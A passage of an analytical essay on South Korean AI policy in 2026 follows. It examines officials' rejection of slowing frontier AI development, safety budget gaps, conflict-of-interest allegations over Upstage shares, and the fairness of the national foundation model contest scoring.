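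박 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지*, read the post as a formal decision to accelerate. On 6 October Bae went further and told the National Assembly that Amodei's warning was self-contradictory, according to 이 (2026) in *배경훈, 아모데이 AI 위험 경고에 "이율배반적"*. The criticism has some merit, since Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 5.5, within two weeks of the essay, but Anthropic could be contributing to the danger and still be right about it.

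### Ha's seminar

Ha held a seminar on the pacing debate at the council on 1 October. According to the Electronic Times, he opened by granting that progress in AI has made it more dangerous, but said the important thing was to find a way for Korea to become a leading country. He said Korea needed safe frontier AI if it wanted to join the top three.

iNews24's report of the seminar shows that the speakers did not all stress the same thing. Kim Sung-hoon, the head of Upstage, argued that slowing down at home would make the gap with the big foreign companies permanent. Korea should first acquire AI that can improve itself, he said, and only then consider slowing down and adding safeguards in line with the rest of the world. Upstage is still in the national foundation model project, so he has a direct interest in the answer. His order of events is also the wrong way round. AI that improves itself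 is exactly what Amodei thinks people may fail to control, and safeguards are of most use before it exists.

Choi Dae-seon, who directs an AI safety research centre at Soongsil University, said the existing legal categories can't adequately manage frontier risk. One category, high-impact AI, is defined by its use, and the other by the amount of computing. A frontier model is general, so nobody can list its uses in advance, and its abilities are hard to predict from computing alone. Lee Han-ul, vice president of the AI security company Aim Intelligence, wanted Korea to be able to evaluate and control dangerous models independently while also working with other countries. The government doesn't yet have what either of them asked for. Five weeks after their comments, Ha's council adopted its policy of clarifying duties rather than adding them.

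Bae and Ha reach the same conclusion about slowing down, but Ha seems to take the long-term danger more seriously, judging by what he has set up. One of the three task forces reporting directly to him has until June 2027 to find ten additions to the national AI action plan that would prepare Korea for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Bae talks mainly about existing harms. The difference could matter later, but Ha's task force has not produced any policy yet.

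### Does the follower's argument hold?

Bae's is a good argument against Korea slowing down alone, which hardly anyone has proposed. A coordinated slowdown among the leaders would give Korea time to catch up, so it has good reason to want one. Amodei's checkpoints would not hold Korean developers back at first either, because the checkpoints depend on what a model can do. American and Chinese models would reach each checkpoint first, so by the time a Korean model did, the tests would already exist and someone else would have paid to develop them.

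A follower could still be harmed if the leaders wrote the rules to protect themselves. ZDNet Korea reported in September that the companies with the best models were also starting to shape the safety standards. Bae could reasonably say that Korea needs a frontier model to have a say in those standards. Kim Myung-joo partly agrees. He told ZDNet Korea that Korea would volunteer if the United States and China needed a third country to check their models, but he called this a hope for now because Korea would need both frontier technology and skill in evaluation. Yet Kim also says Britain leads the world in evaluation, and its institute got there by testing other people's models since 2023. The institute's yearly budget is about a thirtieth of what Korea plans to spend on chips for the frontier AI project.

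The argument gets weaker if that project succeeds, because its training runs could quickly reach the AI Basic Act's computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations. As a rough calculation, if each of a contest team's 1,000 or so chips sustains 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in training, a generous estimate, the team needs 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 19 months, to reach the threshold. It can't get there in a six-month round. The frontier project's 10,000 newer chips would get there in about 58 days, even if they were no faster.

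At that point Korea would be building the kind of model for which its law requires extra care, and Bae could no longer argue that only the leaders have to worry. The developer could still argue that these duties don't apply because its model does not gravely endanger basic rights. The state would have money invested in the company. The six people at the AI Safety Institute would have to test the model, unless the government hires more before then.

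Bae promised to go "faster but safer", but the 2027 budget plan does much more for speed than for safety. *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026) reports a breakdown that Lee Ju-hee, another Democratic Party lawmaker, got from the ministry. Models, computing and data receive 6.149 trillion won. Safety and trust receive 27.4 billion, which has to cover testing, work against deepfakes and ethical assessment. The ratio is 224 to 1, up from 36 to 1 in 2024. It somewhat exaggerates the neglect, because chips cost far more than evaluators and the two areas don't need equal funding. But spending on performance rises by 116% and spending on safety by 36%, which is harder to excuse when Bae's principle would have safety keep up.

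Cybersecurity, a danger Bae himself had named, also did badly. The government's budget proposal left out the money his ministry had requested to run a new centre that looks for weaknesses in important computer systems, even though officials had identified about 1,200 companies where a breach would do wide damage. 안 and 서 (2026) report in *"AI 해킹 관련 센터 운영 예산 반영 안돼"* that Bae said other items had taken priority and that he would try to get the money with parliament's help. He also promised to bring forward the security-focused model.

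On 23 October, less than three months before "AI for All" was due to open as a free service for every citizen, the opposition lawmaker Kim Jang-kyom asked who would pay if it gave a pensioner wrong advice about a state pension. The service involves several companies and models, and parliament's research service doubts that the state could easily compensate users directly. *"모두의 AI 오류 피해 누가 배상하나"* (서 and 안, 2026) reports that Bae answered that there is always a company providing the service and that he would make the division of responsibility clear.

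At the hearing on 6 October, Lee Ju-hee accused the ministry of only pressing the accelerator on AI, and the ministry promised to announce new safety measures in December (이데일리, *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)*, 2026). More testers for the institute and a legal right to examine models before release would do the most to make Bae's safety controls effective.

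## What are the objections to putting company executives in charge of AI policy?

Lee's government described choosing company executives as an emergency measure. When Lee nominated Bae in June 2025, a presidential official said the government was bringing in business people to break down barriers between the public and private sectors and revive the economy. The official also mentioned a fear that Korea would find no new source of growth in the next five or ten years, according to Asia Business Daily's *Bae Kyunghoon, Born in 1976 and Head of LG AI Research Institute*.

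Choi Byung-ho, an AI researcher at Korea University, told Ahn that only a handful of Koreans could handle a frontier model from start to finish, and that Bae was one of them. He said AI was changing from week to week, so the country couldn't risk giving the job to "a generalist or bureaucrat". Hwang Yong-sik, who teaches business at Sejong University, argued that the government can't advance AI without private companies. That is a good reason to work with companies, but not necessarily to have their executives run the ministry.

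Besides Bae and Ha, Lee appointed Han Seong-sook, a former chief executive of Naver, as minister for small businesses in his first cabinet. 장 reported in June 2026 that he had nominated her as prime minister. Lee Hae-min worked at Google before entering politics, so former employees of technology companies have held all three senior AI posts since September 2026.

### Does AI crowd out other science?

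A week after Bae took office, Oh Se-jung, a physicist and former president of Seoul National University, wrote that scientists worried two AI specialists at the top would neglect other fields (Oh, 2025, *New science minister faces urgent tasks in AI, research and talent retention*). Some people also doubted that a man from the private sector would understand public institutions. A ministry official told the Asia Business Daily that staff were surprised, because ministers had usually been academics or administrators. The newspaper's *Bae Kyung Hoon* also reports fears that basic science and telecoms policy would be sidelined.

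Oh himself mostly defended the appointments. He thought AI was important enough to justify a temporary focus and hoped private-sector experience would help with Korea's inefficient public research spending. As a physicist, he had no obvious professional reason to favour AI, so his defence carries some weight. But he wanted Bae to repair the damage from 2024, when Yoon's government cut university grants for basic research so sharply that some graduate students changed careers. Yoon later promised to restore total research spending, but not the small long-term grants. Bae promised to bring those back in his inaugural speech. He had already agreed at his confirmation hearing that basic science needed more investment, according to Asia Business Daily's *Confirmation Hearing Ends After 9 Hours*.

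The criticism had sharpened by August 2026, when 정 wrote that the science ministry was behaving like a ministry of AI under an "AI first" policy. He argued that research needs ten-year plans, while a president with a single five-year term wants visible results. He gave no figures for what other fields had lost.

The 2027 budget only partly supports him. AI gets 9.4 trillion won of the ministry's 29.7 trillion, or about 32%. AI spending rises by 84%, or roughly 4.3 trillion won, but the frontier AI project alone costs 4.675 trillion, so without it the ministry would be spending slightly less on AI than in 2026. The Future Response Fund is to finance that project, so the money doesn't seem to have been taken from laboratories, though the project may have competed with them for the finance authorities' approval. The small university grants are a better test of Bae's promise than the AI total.

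### Ha's shares in Upstage

The most detailed charge of a conflict of interest concerns Upstage, the start-up still in the national foundation model project. In 2021, while Ha was working at Naver, he became an outside adviser to Upstage on AI education. The company paid him with 10,000 shares at their face value of 100 won each, vesting over six years. He still held them when he joined the presidential office in June 2025. Two months later, Bae's ministry chose Upstage as one of the project's five teams.

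According to the company's account in Asia Business Daily's *Upstage*, Ha put the 5,556 shares he had already earned into a blind trust, as the Public Service Ethics Act requires. The company says he returned the other 4,444 to Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, in August 2025 for 100 won each, or about $300 in all.

Han Dong-hoon made the shares an issue in the Busan by-election. He called it a serious conflict of interest that Upstage had entered the contest and received money from the state-backed National Growth Fund while Ha was in office. Jun (2026) reports in *Upstage faces IPO uncertainty amid ex-presidential secretary's shareholding controversy* that the entire investment of 560 billion won came from the fund, but the news site Pressian later reported that 130 billion came from the fund and 430 billion from private investors.

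Hong Jong-ki, a lawyer close to Han Dong-hoon, asked why anyone would give up shares for 100 won each when they reportedly traded privately for tens of thousands. He suspected that Kim Sung-hoon was keeping them for Ha until he left government. Upstage replied that its contract reserves returned shares for recruitment and staff pay. If so, Kim cannot simply keep the shares or return them to Ha as a favour, but Upstage might still be able to hire Ha later and pay him in shares again.

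Han Dong-hoon's side also seems to have exaggerated the sum. In a television debate on 28 May 2026, Han Dong-hoon cited reports that the stock was worth 10 billion won. At the price Hong gave, all 10,000 shares would have been worth less than 1 billion. He then asked whether Naver had approved the holding, and Ha said the head of his organisation at Naver had approved it. Asia Business Daily's *Ha Jungwoo Raises 'Pseudo-Campaign Office Allegations'* reports the exchange.

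The shares in the blind trust are the more serious problem. An investment banker told Jun that Upstage's place in the contest was one of the main reasons for its valuation of more than a trillion won. The government Ha worked for could therefore raise the value of shares he knew he had put into the trust. A blind trust takes away the owner's control, but he keeps his financial interest until the trustee sells, and Upstage didn't mention a sale in its statement. Ha's campaign said that nobody had followed the legal duties of office more strictly, but he may well have followed them and still had a conflict of interest.

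On 10 November 2026 Cho Bae-sook, a People Power Party lawmaker, told parliament's budget committee that the ministry had chosen Upstage after Ha began to shape AI policy, and had dropped Naver. She warned of a "second Daejang-dong", a property scandal from President Lee's time as mayor of Seongnam. Her argument relied on Ha's conflict of interest and the outcome, without evidence that he had used his influence. Vice Minister Ryu replied that outside experts had chosen fairly and that Ha had no influence at all.

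The dates support Ryu's denial for the second round, because Ha left the government in April 2026 and returned 13 days after the August result. The denial has less support for the original selection and the first evaluation, when Ha was senior secretary.

### LG, Naver and the judges

Bae's ministry runs a contest in which his former laboratory is competing. In the first round, in January 2026, LG came first and Naver Cloud was eliminated. Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026) gives Ryu's explanation that the contest required teams to train their own weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Naver had instead taken its video and audio encoders, which turn pictures and sound into a form the model can process, from an existing open model and left their weights unchanged.

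Naver said that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed ones played a small part, but the evaluation was already over. Ryu promised more specific standards for the next round, which suggests that the original ones were too loose. He declined to publish the other teams' scores. Naver's elimination doesn't fit the claim that Bae and Ha simply favour their former employers. Naver Cloud did win the separate cybersecurity project on 3 September, three days after Ha took up his council post, but the selection was probably well under way before he arrived.

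LG's survival in August is harder to judge. *Top AAII Motif Eliminated* (Kim, 2026) lists the teams' results on the Artificial Analysis index, where LG came last. The ministry at first withheld the final scores, but it published the totals on 27 August after Motif demanded them and the other teams agreed. *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses ‘Fairness’ of Dokpamo Evaluation* (Kim, 2026) includes these totals ("Dokpamo" is the contest's Korean nickname).

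| Team | Artificial Analysis index | Final score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 35 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 37 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 69.0 |
| Motif (eliminated) | 47 | 65.8 |

The ministry's expert judges gave LG the highest mark, 29.5 out of 35. Kim (2026), in *LG Corp. Ranks First in Expert Evaluations by Dokpamo*, reports comments from two experts. One complained that LG had made its model bigger without training it properly afterwards, and asked what was innovative about that. The other wondered whether the ministry had excluded the people who best understood model development because they had ties to the teams. If so, the rules against conflicts of interest may have made the panel less competent.

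The scores allow a rough test of whether generous judging kept LG ahead of Motif. LG finished 3.2 points ahead, and the highest and lowest expert marks differed by only 2.4. If the judges had given LG the lowest of the four marks instead of the highest, it would have ended on 66.6 and still beaten Motif. For biased marking to explain the result, the judges would have had to mark Motif down as well as LG up.

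Motif was about four points ahead of LG on the Artificial Analysis part of the evaluation, so LG must have outscored Motif by about seven points on everything else. At most 2.4 of those points came from the expert judges. The rest came from a public agency's benchmark and from user tests by 49 AI specialists and 185 members of the public.

The ministry took some care over the judging. The expert panel had three members from industry, five from universities and two from research institutes. Each team's highest and lowest marks didn't count. For the public test, officials drew 200 names at random from about 1,400 applicants and checked their employers for conflicts of interest, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*. Ryu said the public's marks did not affect who advanced.

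The design of the contest could still have been biased. The ministry assigned 35 points to the expert judges' scores and 25 to the Artificial Analysis index, which helped LG. It says it consulted all four teams and that none objected to the final plan, which weakens any later complaint by Motif. But when Kim reported on the panel, the ministry had not disclosed what the judges asked, how the teams answered or what earned the high marks, so outsiders couldn't check the judges' reasoning.

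Bae's part is less clear than Ha's. Press coverage of his hearing and of the contest does not establish whether he held LG shares or whether he stays out of decisions about his old laboratory. The ministry has defended the contest by pointing to outside judges, not to any recusal by Bae. Publishing a recusal would have little downside for him. It would matter more in the frontier AI project, which LG could apply for when the call opens. An official said in August that a single company could lead that project.

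### Do former executives favour light regulation?

Companies expected to gain influence from the appointments. Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Ha Jungwoo Appointed as Chief of AI for Lee Administration* describes Ha as the industry's "representative voice", who sometimes attended more than 40 events a month. One source hoped his move would give private companies' views more weight. Cho Joon-hee, the head of the Korea Artificial Intelligence and Software Industry Association, looked forward to "genuinely industry-based AI policies". These hopes are not improper, but the government also has to regulate these companies.

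Bae's position on fines is the best evidence that he brought the industry's preferences into government. Answering a lawmaker at his hearing on 14 July 2025, six months before the AI Basic Act took effect, he supported changing the law to suspend its fines (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea science minister nominee backs delaying AI law's fine provision*). He had still been running LG's laboratory three weeks before the hearing. His ministry later granted a grace period on the fines.

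It is harder to show that he did this for LG. The maximum fine was too small to give LG much reason to fight it, and start-ups that had no plan for complying probably gained more from the delay than LG did. No evidence has emerged that LG or Naver obtained a regulatory decision through its former executive.

The complaints about weak protection from critics such as Minbyun and Lee Ju-hee don't depend on motives. They would be just as serious if a career civil servant had been minister. People with careers in technology also don't all share the same views on regulation. Lee Hae-min promoted the AI Basic Act, while Ha argued against having a general law.

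Under Ha, the council adopted a policy of adding few new duties for companies, which is weak evidence that he is still acting for his old industry. A government with no former executives in it might well choose the same policy to catch up with the United States and China.
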